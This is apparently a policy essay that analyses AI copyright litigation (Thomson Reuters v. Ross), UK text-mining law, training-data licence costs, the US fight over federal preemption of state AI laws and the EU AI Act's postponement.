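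The first US appeals court to consider whether AI training can be fair use ruled on September 29, 2026, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. The case concerned Ross Intelligence, a startup that built an AI search engine for legal research. Ross trained it on about 25,000 memos in which a contractor paired legal questions with passages from judicial opinions. The contractor based many of the questions on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters writes for its research service, Westlaw.

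Ross, whose product searched court opinions for lawyers, repeatedly argued that the case was too important for it to lose. In 2025 it said that future innovation in AI "depends on a finding of fair use in this instance" (Speight, 2025, *Third Circ grants first ‘fair use’ AI and copyright appeal*). In March 2026 it wrote to the court that fair use was "paramount" to national security because the government relies heavily on AI models, which need training data. The letter, described in Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026), cited Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

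The judges were not persuaded. Writing for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) said that although the case appeared to concern the future of legal AI, it was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose, to build a direct competitor to Westlaw, and the court held that this was not fair use. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* reports that the same court had ruled in April that a company was probably entitled to republish building standards that governments had made part of the law. The court was therefore willing to protect a new online service when the copyright owner hadn't proved that it had lost business.

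The ruling doesn't settle the cases against the large developers. Ross's system only returned passages from existing opinions and didn't generate text. Before the hearing, Jahner (2026) pointed out in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* that Ross also copied less creative material and competed more directly with its source than Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI does. The court stressed that the case was not about generative AI, but lawyers expect litigants to test its reasoning in cases that are almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

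*Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026), written for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, treated the *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* ruling as a warning to chatbot makers. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) called the ruling a disservice to fair use, which shows that even writers' groups disagree. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) reports that, as of November 5, 2026, US courts had not settled whether AI companies may train on copyrighted work. This uncertainty has not stopped American developers, who have spent years building frontier models without knowing whether they will have to pay.

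### The British dispute

British law has no general doctrine of fair use. Since 2014 it has let researchers doing noncommercial work copy material they can lawfully read in order to analyze it by computer (text and data mining). A company that copies protected works in Britain to train a commercial model generally needs permission.

The government was slow to say whether it would change this. In May 2024 the Lords Communications and Digital Committee, which had received OpenAI's evidence, called the government's work on copyright "inadequate and deteriorating". The committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, said that the government's inaction amounted to endorsing what technology companies were doing. That December, a new government proposed a copyright exception for commercial text and data mining. Developers would be allowed to train on any work they had lawful access to unless the owner had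 opted out, and they would have to disclose more about their sources.

Musicians, writers and newspapers campaigned against the exception because copyright owners would have to find and refuse every developer. Only 3% of those who answered the government's online questionnaire supported it, while 88% wanted developers to need a licence in every case. Such questionnaires mostly attract people with a stake in the answer, so they measure the strength of the opposition better than the views of the public. OpenAI disliked the proposal because it thought the opt-out would restrict developers too much. Lehane told the White House that letting owners opt out would create the same barriers to AI development as in the European Union.

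Nick Clegg, a former deputy prime minister who had recently left a senior post at Meta, gave the best-known warning in May 2025. He thought it reasonable for artists to opt out, but said that if Britain alone made developers ask permission first, it would "basically kill the AI industry in this country overnight". This is a race argument because the harm he predicted depends on other countries not doing the same, though it concerns Britain's industry rather than AI as a whole.

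British law already required permission for most commercial training, yet Britain had an AI industry, including Google DeepMind, which is a problem for Clegg's argument. One reason the industry could exist under that law is that companies can train their models in other countries. Getty Images, which sells photographs, dropped the main training claim in its London lawsuit against the image-generator company Stability AI in 2025 because it lacked evidence that the training had happened in Britain. A strict national rule could therefore leave a country with fewer data centers and engineers while doing little for its artists. That is a good reason for countries to coordinate their rules, but it gives little reason to expect the industry to die.

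The House of Lords voted several times for an amendment by the film director Beeban Kidron that would have made developers reveal which works they had used, but the government had the House of Commons remove it each time. The Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025 without that duty and instead required ministers to publish an economic assessment and a report on copyright and AI within nine months. In the report, published in March 2026, the government said it no longer supported the exception with an opt-out, had no preferred option, and wanted more evidence before changing the law.

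### What licences cost

Companies have been buying training data since at least 2023. They rarely publish the terms, but news organizations have reported some prices:

| Material | Buyer | Reported price |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp's newspapers | OpenAI | Over $250 million for five years |
| The New York Times | Amazon | $20 million to $25 million a year |
| Reddit posts | Google | About $60 million a year |
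| Some HarperCollins books | Microsoft | $5,000 a book for three years |

Large developers can easily afford deals of this size. OpenAI's revenue was about $3.7 billion in 2024, the year it signed with News Corp, so the deal cost it a little over 1% of sales. Some of these payments also cover the right to show articles to users, so training rights alone should cost less.

Books would cost more because there are so many of them. At HarperCollins's price, a million books would cost $5 billion for three years, or about $17 billion over a decade. The ten-year cost is less than 4% of Meta's lowest ten-year forecast. But the first $5 billion is more than the $2 billion to $3 billion Meta expected from generative AI in 2025, so Meta would have to pay well before most of the revenue arrived. Meta already spent about $72 billion that year on data centers and other capital projects, which will also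 take years to pay off.

The claim that paying is impossible looks much stronger for the web as a whole. A 100,000-word book at $5,000 costs five cents a word. Meta trained Llama 3 on over 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which would cost about $550 billion at that price. That figure is too high, because text such as forum posts is far cheaper in bulk, as Reddit's deal shows. But Reddit can sell its users' posts because its terms of service give it the right to. For millions of small websites, finding the owner and agreeing on a price could cost more than the text is worth.

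Meta ran into this problem even with books. According to Chhabria's ruling, Meta's head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on licences, and the company approached several major publishers. Some ignored it, and only one proposed a price. Most publishers did not hold the rights to license books for AI training. Individual authors held those rights, and no organization sold them collectively. Meta gave up on licences after finding that a shadow library contained most of the books it had been negotiating for.

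Chhabria concluded that a market would develop if developers had no free alternative. That seems likely for books and newspapers, since publishers can ask authors for the rights in new contracts. Meta's talks ended when it found the books for free, which partly supports his conclusion. But such a market takes time to set up, as Meta's experience also shows, and a developer that waited for one while its rivals used pirated copies would have fallen behind. A rule that binds all developers at once would remove that disadvantage, at least among those it can reach.

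### Small developers and missing owners

A licence for a million books costs the same whether the buyer is Meta or a startup with ten employees. If courts require licences for all training data, the largest companies may be the only ones able to train a general model from scratch. Lehane of OpenAI made a related point when he wrote that unpredictable access to data hurts "smaller, newer entrants with limited budgets". He is right about this, although OpenAI is not such a company.

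Lawsuits also burden small companies. Ross, founded by three computer science students, closed in early 2021, saying that the case had left it unable to raise money. The appeals court ruled more than five years later. A clear rule in either direction might have been better for Ross than a flexible doctrine that took so long to apply.

Small developers have cheaper options, such as adapting an existing open model or using openly licensed text. If higher courts agree with Alsup, they can also buy used books and scan them for a few dollars each. Legislators could tie licence fees to revenue, much as American radio stations pay for music, so that a startup owes little until it earns something. This would answer the objection about small companies without making the data free for large ones.

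Developers cannot buy licences from the owners of orphan works at any price, because these are works still in copyright whose owners nobody can identify or find. The British Library has estimated that they make up about 40% of its in-copyright collection. Since 2014 the British government has sold licences for them, but an applicant must first search carefully for the owner of each work, and a licence lasts at most seven years and is valid only in Britain. A museum that wants to print one photograph can manage this, but for a developer with a million old pamphlets, the searches would cost far more than the licences.

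The choice between requiring permission and letting owners opt out matters most for orphan works, whose copyright owners can't be identified or found. If developers need permission, they cannot use these works at all, even though there may be no one left to benefit from the protection. Under an opt-out rule, they can use all of them, including works whose owners are alive but don't know about the use. Scandinavian countries have a third arrangement, extended collective licensing, in which an organization representing many authors can also license the works of authors who never joined. The organization sets money aside for nonmembers who come forward, and they may withdraw their works.

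## The campaign to override US state AI laws

In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for federal law to override state rules on frontier models, and counted 781 state AI bills that year. Google made a similar request the same month. Both companies were asking for preemption. A valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all.

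Federal preemption can leave states more or less freedom to regulate. The federal minimum wage is a floor, so states may require higher pay. But when Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, it ended federal control of fares and also barred states from controlling them.

An AI model on the internet is available in every state, so its developer has to follow each state's law, build separate versions or block some users. A single national rule would save that work. It would also give companies a single legislature to lobby, and Congress has passed few technology laws. Companies that want one clear rule and companies that want no rules can therefore both ask Congress to preempt state laws. They differ only in what federal rule they would accept in exchange.

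### The ten-year moratorium

On May 22, 2025, the House of Representatives passed President Trump's tax and spending bill by 215 votes to 214. One section barred states and cities from enforcing nearly all of their laws on AI for ten years. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for the bill, said later that she had not known the section was there and would have voted no.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes preemption as the idea that Congress should override state laws with national standards, but the moratorium contained no national standard. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group that opposed it, identified five areas in which states had already passed laws that the moratorium could affect: consumer protection, government use of AI, children's online safety, transparency by developers and deployers, and harms from generated content.

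Senate Republicans were using a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority but excludes provisions with no real bearing on the budget. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, describes how Senator Ted Cruz of Texas adapted the moratorium to fit the procedure. His first version was much like the House's. The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on what the procedure allows, raised concerns, and Cruz then tied enforcement more closely to federal broadband money. The bill added $500 million to the broadband program, but the think tank argued that a state with AI laws could lose its share of the whole $42.5 billion.

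Cruz then agreed with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, on a five-year version with exceptions for child safety, but she soon abandoned the deal. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Hung (2026) calls the vote "a clear rejection", which is true of the moratorium as written. But the margin overstates the opposition to preemption, because Cruz himself voted for removal after the deal collapsed.

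### Executive Order 14365

In November, Republican lawmakers tried again, circulating new language to stop states from enforcing AI laws, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. They hoped to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Trump, Cruz and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported a moratorium, according to S&P Global (2025). Greene and fellow House Republicans Thomas Massie and Chip Roy opposed the attempt as federal overreach, Reason (2025) reported. Congress left preemption out of the defense bill.

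Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also barred states whose laws the administration considers "onerous" from receiving some federal broadband funding, mainly the money left over after they pay for internet connections.

A president cannot preempt a state law by executive order, so the task force has to persuade a judge that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal law. The funding condition can work without a court ruling, because a state might give up a law to keep the money. Cruz's revised moratorium, which the Senate had just rejected, would have put similar pressure on states.

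The next month, David Sacks, then still Trump's AI adviser, defended the order with the race argument. Fortune (2026) quotes him as worrying that America could lose to its rivals if it had "1,200 different AI laws in the states". That number is close to the 1,134 AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2025, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that also wants preemption. CCIA counted 131 that became law.

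### Utah, Colorado and Connecticut

The administration also discouraged state laws informally. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House, proposed a frontier AI bill in 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill failed in the state Senate after the White House sent a letter opposing it. Fiefia then won a state Senate seat, defeating an incumbent from his own party.

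The federal government went to court against Colorado's 2024 AI law, which required developers and users of AI in decisions such as hiring and lending to take reasonable care against discrimination. Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued to block the law in April 2026, before it took effect, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side later that month. The department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it pressed companies to correct for unequal results between groups while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity.

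This argument would apply equally to a federal law with the same text, so the case was a poor test of the claim that differing state laws hold AI back. In May, Colorado's legislators replaced the law with a narrower one that takes effect in January 2027.

Connecticut passed a broad AI law, SB 5, despite the executive order. CCIA opposed it at a hearing in March and asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it in May, warning of "a fragmented regulatory environment", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lamont, a Democrat who had resisted earlier AI bills because he feared they would hurt the state's economy, signed it.

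### Offering federal rules in exchange

After the Senate vote, the Institute for Law & AI predicted that any new moratorium would need "some kind of substantive federal AI policy" attached to have a realistic chance of passing. Supporters of preemption moved slowly in that direction. In January 2026 a coalition of conservative groups asked Congress for a limited period of preemption while legislators developed a national framework. Their letter, Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), said this would provide a single, predictable standard. On March 20 the White House published its own framework for legislation, in which it asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

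Temporary preemption addresses part of the objection to the ten-year moratorium, but Congress can extend a temporary law. In 1998, Congress banned new state taxes on internet access for three years. It kept renewing the ban and made it permanent in 2016.

On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that states could still have regulated how people use or deploy AI. In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*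 adds that the draft also covered incident reporting, whistleblowers and outside evaluators.

News reports disagreed about whether the draft bill would override the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* said it would not. But Trahan's office had said the bill would "federalize" them, and Roll Call noted that the text did not distinguish this from preemption. State attorneys general would have enforced the federal duties instead.

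Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation and a former Democratic congressman, called this "a generational mistake" that would turn the existing floor of state laws into a federal ceiling. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, another critic of the industry, said that the draft traded away state protections "for nothing in return". Her claim is too strong for frontier safety, where the draft imposed real duties. It is fairer for child safety, because an ordinary law on chatbots for children has little in common with a plan for preventing catastrophes. But Obernolte and Trahan meant to leave alone laws on the use of AI, so the states' losses on child safety would have depended on how broadly courts read "development".

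### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on July 23. According to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its duties increase with a company's size:

- Every covered developer would publish a report on a new model's abilities and risks by the day of release.
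- A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years would also publish a safety plan and undergo a yearly independent audit.
- A developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion of such spending would also retain a federally licensed evaluator, who could see unredacted records at any time.

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or release of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after a new finding. Disobeying an order could cost a developer $10 million per violation per day. On frontier safety, the bill offered more than the states would have given up, because California and New York require neither audits nor evaluators and cannot suspend a model this way.

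In return, Section 9 would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, audits and incident reports. The summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of this kind of law. Section 9 would have left in place laws on the use of AI and laws protecting minors.

The compute threshold makes such a ceiling risky. According to Kaplan of Anthropic, most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, so they might have escaped the federal duties. Under the bill, a Commerce Department official could raise the threshold by rule, but Trahan's summary includes no power to lower it. Section 9 might then have blocked a state from covering these models. This seems to me the best argument against a federal ceiling, even one that comes with serious rules, because only Congress could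 correct a mistake in the definitions.

On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill with floor preemption, meaning that federal law would set a minimum and states could keep or pass laws that protect people more. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. Under the revised bill, a flawed federal definition could no longer stop states from acting, but companies would not get most of what they wanted, because a developer would have to satisfy the federal law and every stricter state law. Developers might still benefit if states accepted the federal minimum and stopped writing their own laws.

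### CCIA's $600 billion

On November 28, 2025, while Congress was considering the defense bill, the trade group CCIA published the most precise claim about the benefits of preemption. In *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. CFO Dive reported the estimate and noted that CCIA lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google.

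The smaller part, $39 billion, comes from cheaper contractors. The government spends about $126 billion a year on professional services such as consulting and accounting, or about $1.3 trillion over ten years. Wagener cites a CCIA report, based on a survey, in which AI tools make workers 15% more productive. He supposes that preemption increases these firms' use of AI by 20%, so productivity rises by 20% of 15%, or 3%. He then assumes that competition forces the firms to pass the whole gain on as lower prices, which would save the government 3% of $1.3 trillion, or $39 billion.

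He gives no evidence for the 20%. The multiplication is also correct only if another 20% of all the workers start using AI. If 40% of them already use it and preemption raises that share by a fifth, only another 8% of them start using it, and the savings fall to about $16 billion.

The larger part, $561 billion, is extra tax revenue. Wagener starts with a forecast from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise US output by 1.5% by 2035. He phases in this gain from 2026, which gives about $3.2 trillion of extra output over the decade, and assumes the Treasury collects 17.3% of it.

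The problem is that his table counts all of AI's expected gain in output with preemption and none of it in output without. He therefore assumes that state laws would keep AI from adding anything to the economy for ten years. Yet he says elsewhere in the article that AI already makes workers 15% more productive, although states had enacted 131 AI laws that year. And in his calculation for contractors, preemption raises adoption by only a fifth.

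Halving both effects halves the total to $300 billion, but this still credits preemption with half of everything AI adds to the economy. It is more consistent to apply the 20% from the first calculation to the second as well, so that preemption makes AI's gain a fifth larger than it would otherwise have been. The last row of this table halves that effect to 10%:

| What preemption does | Extra tax revenue | Cheaper contractors | Total through 2035 |
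|---|---|---|---|
| CCIA's assumptions | $561 billion | $39 billion | $600 billion |
| Both of CCIA's effects halved | $281 billion | $20 billion | $300 billion |
| Raises AI's gain and adoption by 20% | $112 billion | $39 billion | $151 billion |
| Raises AI's gain and adoption by 10% | $56 billion | $20 billion | $76 billion |

With the 20% effect, the savings are about $15 billion a year. This is a substantial sum, but it is less than 1% of the $2.2 trillion deficit that the Congressional Budget Office expects for 2030.

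Wagener's forecast of AI's gains is cautious, as he says. A Goldman Sachs forecast he also cites is about seven times as large, and a 20% effect on a gain of that size would be worth more than $700 billion. A supporter of preemption could therefore reach CCIA's total without crediting preemption with all of AI's benefits, but would need both a much more optimistic forecast than Wagener's and some evidence for the 20%.

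Penn Wharton, CCIA's own source, was more careful. It estimated that all of AI's effects together could reduce federal deficits by $400 billion from 2026 to 2035, according to Knowledge at Wharton, and called even that projection premature. CCIA expects more revenue than that from removing state laws alone, though the two figures don't measure quite the same thing, since deficits depend on spending as well as taxes.

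Six months earlier, in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), Wagener had put the savings at up to $269 billion, $204 billion of it from taxes. His estimate then more than doubled, although he had switched to a smaller productivity boost and a more cautious growth forecast. The increase came mainly from letting the gains accumulate in November, whereas in May he had added the same $120 billion to output every year. Accumulating them is the better method, but neither article measures how much state laws slow AI adoption, and the whole estimate depends on that.

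### What differing laws cost

Other evidence on the cost of state laws is thin. Jordan Crenshaw of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce cites a projection by the Common Sense Institute, a business-friendly think tank, that Colorado's 2024 law would eliminate 40,000 jobs and $7 billion of output. That is more than 1% of Colorado's roughly 3 million jobs, which is a lot for a law about discrimination in automated decisions. Nobody can check the projection, because Colorado replaced the law before it took effect. Crenshaw says the Chamber has also estimated what comprehensive AI rules would cost if they applied nationwide.

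Privacy law is a closer comparison, since states have been passing their own privacy laws since 2018. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that receives money from technology companies, estimated in 2022 that fifty different privacy laws would cost businesses over $1 trillion over ten years, including at least $200 billion for small firms. This too was a forecast, and it assumed that every state would pass a law, but only about twenty have.

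The concern about small firms is reasonable even without a good estimate of the total cost of compliance. If reading a state's AI law and adjusting a product to it costs $10,000, doing so for all fifty states costs $500,000. That is negligible for Google but a quarter of the revenue of a startup with $2 million in sales. Lawsuits add to the disadvantage, because an insurer may refuse to cover a small company for a legal risk that a large one can bear by itself.

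The cost of complying with many state laws depends on how they differ. If one state requires an incident report within 15 days and another within 72 hours, a company can satisfy both by reporting within 72 hours. Complying with fifty such laws costs little more than complying with the strictest one. Contradictory laws are much worse because no single product can satisfy them. Wagener warns that developers would have to choose which state to leave, but he gives no example of two enacted laws that conflict in this way.

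Small firms are also mostly exempt from the laws that the federal bills would have overridden. SB 53's heavier duties and all of the RAISE Act apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A ten-person company that sells hiring software is more likely to be burdened by laws on how businesses use AI, which both of Obernolte and Trahan's bills left in place. The ten-year moratorium would have helped that company, but the 2026 bills would mainly have helped the largest developers. The burden on small firms is therefore a weak reason to support those bills.

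### Would regulating AI risk a recession?

Sacks made the economic-dependence argument in November 2025, writing on X that a reversal in AI investment would risk a recession and that "We can't afford to go backwards". Asianet Newsable reports that he cited a Wall Street Journal article, and describes AI investment as nearly half of US gross domestic product (GDP) in the first half of the year. The correct figure is about half of GDP growth. Some readers took the post as support for a bailout of AI companies, and Sacks replied that he opposed one.

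He went further in May 2026, after leaving the White House. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote that AI had supplied 75% of GDP growth in the first quarter and that stopping its progress would be "equivalent to halting the U.S. economy".

Even if the 75% figure is right, it doesn't follow that the economy would halt if AI investment stopped rising. Suppose the economy grows by 2% a year and rising AI investment supplies 1.5 points of that. If companies invest the same amount as the year before, AI investment adds nothing to growth, and the economy still grows by 0.5%. It shrinks only if they cut their spending. A large cut could cause a recession, so Sacks's November claim about a reversal is reasonable.

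Estimates of AI's share of growth vary widely because economists count different things. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, calculated that 92% of growth in the first half of 2025 came from investment in information-processing equipment and software, a category that includes much besides AI. He also thought that without the boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices would have raised growth elsewhere, perhaps making up half of the loss.

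At the other extreme, Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, said that AI investment had contributed "basically zero" to growth in 2025. American companies import much of their computing equipment, and GDP counts only domestic production. When a company spends $1 billion on chips from Taiwan, statisticians add $1 billion to investment and subtract $1 billion for imports.

The Economic Policy Institute's *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy* falls between the two. The institute, a think tank close to the labor movement, calls the import share an open question. It also counts the extra spending by people whom AI stocks have made richer, and concludes that this spending and investment together add more than one percentage point to annual growth. It considers the stock boom a bubble. If the institute is right, a fall in AI stocks could hurt the economy whatever legislators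 do.

Bivens, an economist at the institute, estimates that a $10 trillion fall in stocks would cut spending by about $200 billion, or 0.65% of GDP, because people typically spend about two cents less for each dollar they lose in the stock market. He thinks this would be a heavy drag on growth but probably wouldn't push an otherwise healthy economy into recession.

A smaller fall followed the midterm elections of November 2026. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) reports that technology stocks lost $2.5 trillion in the days after Democrats won Congress. This is some evidence that investors expect regulation to be expensive for AI companies, although they may also have been reacting to other expected policies. By Bivens's rule, the loss would reduce spending by about $50 billion, or 0.16% of GDP.

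Sacks would have to show that state laws reduce investment before dependence on AI could count as an argument against them. His own figures are some evidence that they don't. AI's share of growth rose from about half in early 2025 to 75% in early 2026, while states enacted more than a hundred AI laws and SB 53 took effect. Investment might have grown faster without these laws, but there was no sign of a decline.

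The argument is much stronger against a moratorium on building data centers, which Senator Bernie Sanders had called for in December 2025, than against a duty to publish a safety plan. Only the moratorium would directly stop the spending Sacks was talking about.

Tax revenue depends on AI less than CCIA's figures suggest. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) describes a model from the Budget Lab at Yale in which rapid AI-driven growth of 3.3% a year brings in an extra $216 billion in 2030, about a tenth of that year's expected deficit. If AI raises growth only slowly, revenue hardly changes. The gain is limited partly because workers receive a smaller share of national income in the rapid-growth scenario, and the federal government taxes wages more heavily than profits.

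### After the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3, 2026, taking at least seven Senate seats from Republicans, Franzen (2026) reported the next morning in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*. AI companies and their investors had spent heavily on the campaign. More than half of voters told exit pollsters that AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026, *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*). The question combined AI with data centers, so many of these voters may have been thinking of their electricity bills.

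AI then became an issue in the contest to lead the Senate Democrats. On November 19, John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked the two candidates, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, for a plan they could start on their first day. In his letter (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026), he asked for outside evaluation of AI models and clear rules to hold companies accountable. He also wanted the Senate to consider banning AI systems that improve themselves. He did not mention overriding state laws. Van Hollen replied with a plan to require independent evaluation and hold developers liable for the risks they create (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*).

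The FRONTIER Act will expire when the current Congress ends in early January, so Trahan will have to reintroduce it. Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats, according to Hickenlooper, but most bills need 60 votes there, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Democrats can block a federal ceiling, but to pass a federal standard they need some Republican votes and, in practice, Trump's signature. Many Republicans want a ceiling in exchange for any new rules. Unless the two sides agree, the state laws will remain in force, and New York's RAISE Act will take effect on January 1.

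## The European Union's AI Act and its postponement

American AI companies want Congress to pass one law in place of many state laws. The European Union passed a single law for its 27 member countries, the AI Act, in 2024, and companies have since pressed the EU to delay it. The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, and its duties were due to begin in stages over the next three years. According to the law firm Cooley, it covers companies anywhere in the world that put AI on the European market or whose systems' output people use there.

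### Uses and models

One part of the Act regulates what people do with AI. It bans a few uses, such as scoring people on their social behavior, and treats others as high-risk. High-risk systems include software that ranks job applicants, marks exams, sets credit scores or helps the police, and AI that works as a safety component in products such as medical devices. Before selling one, the provider must manage its risks, check its training data for bias, keep records and make sure that a person can oversee it. The provider must also confirm that the system meets these requirements, but for most of the listed uses it can do this without an outside examiner.

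The other part covers general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. Providers must document each model, explain it to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models must also test them for serious dangers, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations.

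That threshold is a tenth of the one in California's SB 53, so it may well include the Claude models that fall below California's. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can change the number without a new law, or apply the rules to a model below it. This flexibility addresses the main weakness of California's threshold, but it gives the Commission the kind of discretion that Andreessen Horowitz objected to in SB 1047.

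A developer of a general-purpose model has to notify the Commission when the model crosses the threshold, but doesn't need permission to release it. The argument that regulation delays AI's benefits is therefore weak against this part of the Act. It is stronger against the rules on high-risk uses, because a company can't sell a hiring tool before finishing the assessment.

### The campaign over general-purpose models

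When the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, few people had heard of general-purpose models. The European Parliament added requirements for them in June 2023. Two weeks later, more than 150 executives from companies including Siemens, Renault and Airbus warned in an open letter that the draft would "jeopardise Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty". They predicted that innovative companies would move abroad and that investors would give up on European models, but they did not estimate what any of the requirements would cost. They wanted the law to state broad principles and leave the details to a specialist body.

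Sam Altman had said in May that OpenAI might "cease operating" in the EU if it could not comply. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave.

The most effective opponent was Mistral, a model developer founded in Paris that spring. Its adviser and shareholder Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, said the Act could kill the company. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed regulating only the uses of AI and letting developers of general-purpose models regulate themselves through codes of conduct. They reasoned that the risk comes from how people use a model. Newsom later made a similar argument when he vetoed SB 1047. Both arguments have the same weakness, since anyone can misuse a general-purpose model directly.

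In December the negotiators kept binding duties but reserved the heavier ones for the most capable models, and they exempted most open models from some of the paperwork. Investors valued Mistral at nearly €12 billion in September 2025, a month after the duties began to apply. Mistral had also signed the Commission's voluntary code of practice on how to meet them, as did OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta refused. Mistral's success shows that a European developer can grow quickly under the rules the EU adopted, but it does not refute Cédric O's warning, which concerned a stricter draft.

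### The Draghi report and the request for a pause

The argument gained a more respected advocate in September 2024, when Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published *The future of European competitiveness*, a report the Commission had requested. Draghi counted about 100 EU laws aimed at technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. He also found that nearly 30% of the European startups that reached a value of $1 billion between 2008 and 2021 had moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States.

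The AI Act cannot have caused any of this, because it had been in force for five weeks and imposed no duties yet. The number of laws also does not show how much they cost. Draghi did not treat regulation as the main problem. He wanted Europe to invest an extra €750 billion to €800 billion a year, and much of his report concerned energy prices, finance and the barriers between national markets.

On July 3, 2025, more than 40 companies, including Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties for high-risk uses and general-purpose models. They complained that European rules were unclear and overlapping. A Commission spokesman answered the next day that there would be no pause and no grace period. The duties for general-purpose models began on schedule in August. In September Draghi called for a pause on the high-risk rules, and in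 November the Commission proposed one.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Commission put the proposal in a package called the Digital Omnibus, which also included changes to data protection law. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that legislators separated the AI part and hurried it through so that it would take effect before the high-risk duties were due to begin on August 2, 2026. It took effect six days before that date.

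| Duty or power | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and policing | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| AI safety components in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-made content, for systems already on sale | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| Telling people that they are talking to a chatbot | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
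| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on "nudifier" apps and AI-made child sexual abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |

The companies had asked for a two-year delay to both parts of the Act. They got 16 months for the main high-risk duties, 12 months for AI in regulated products and no delay for general-purpose models. The postponement therefore helps banks and makers of hiring software much more than frontier developers. The National Law Review warned companies not to mistake it for a broad pause.

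The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the official reasons for the delay. The Act relies on technical standards that specify, for example, how accurate a system has to be and how its provider should test it. These standards were late, and many governments were late in setting up the authorities that would apply the rules. Together these delays produced "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected".

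This workability argument was correct in this case, because companies could not be sure of meeting requirements that nobody had finished writing. But European institutions and standards bodies were at fault for the delay, which is no reason to think that the duties would be too heavy once the standards exist. The Commission had proposed starting the duties when the standards were ready, or by a final deadline at the latest. Parliament and the national governments chose fixed dates instead, so companies will have the same complaint in 2027 if the standards are late again.

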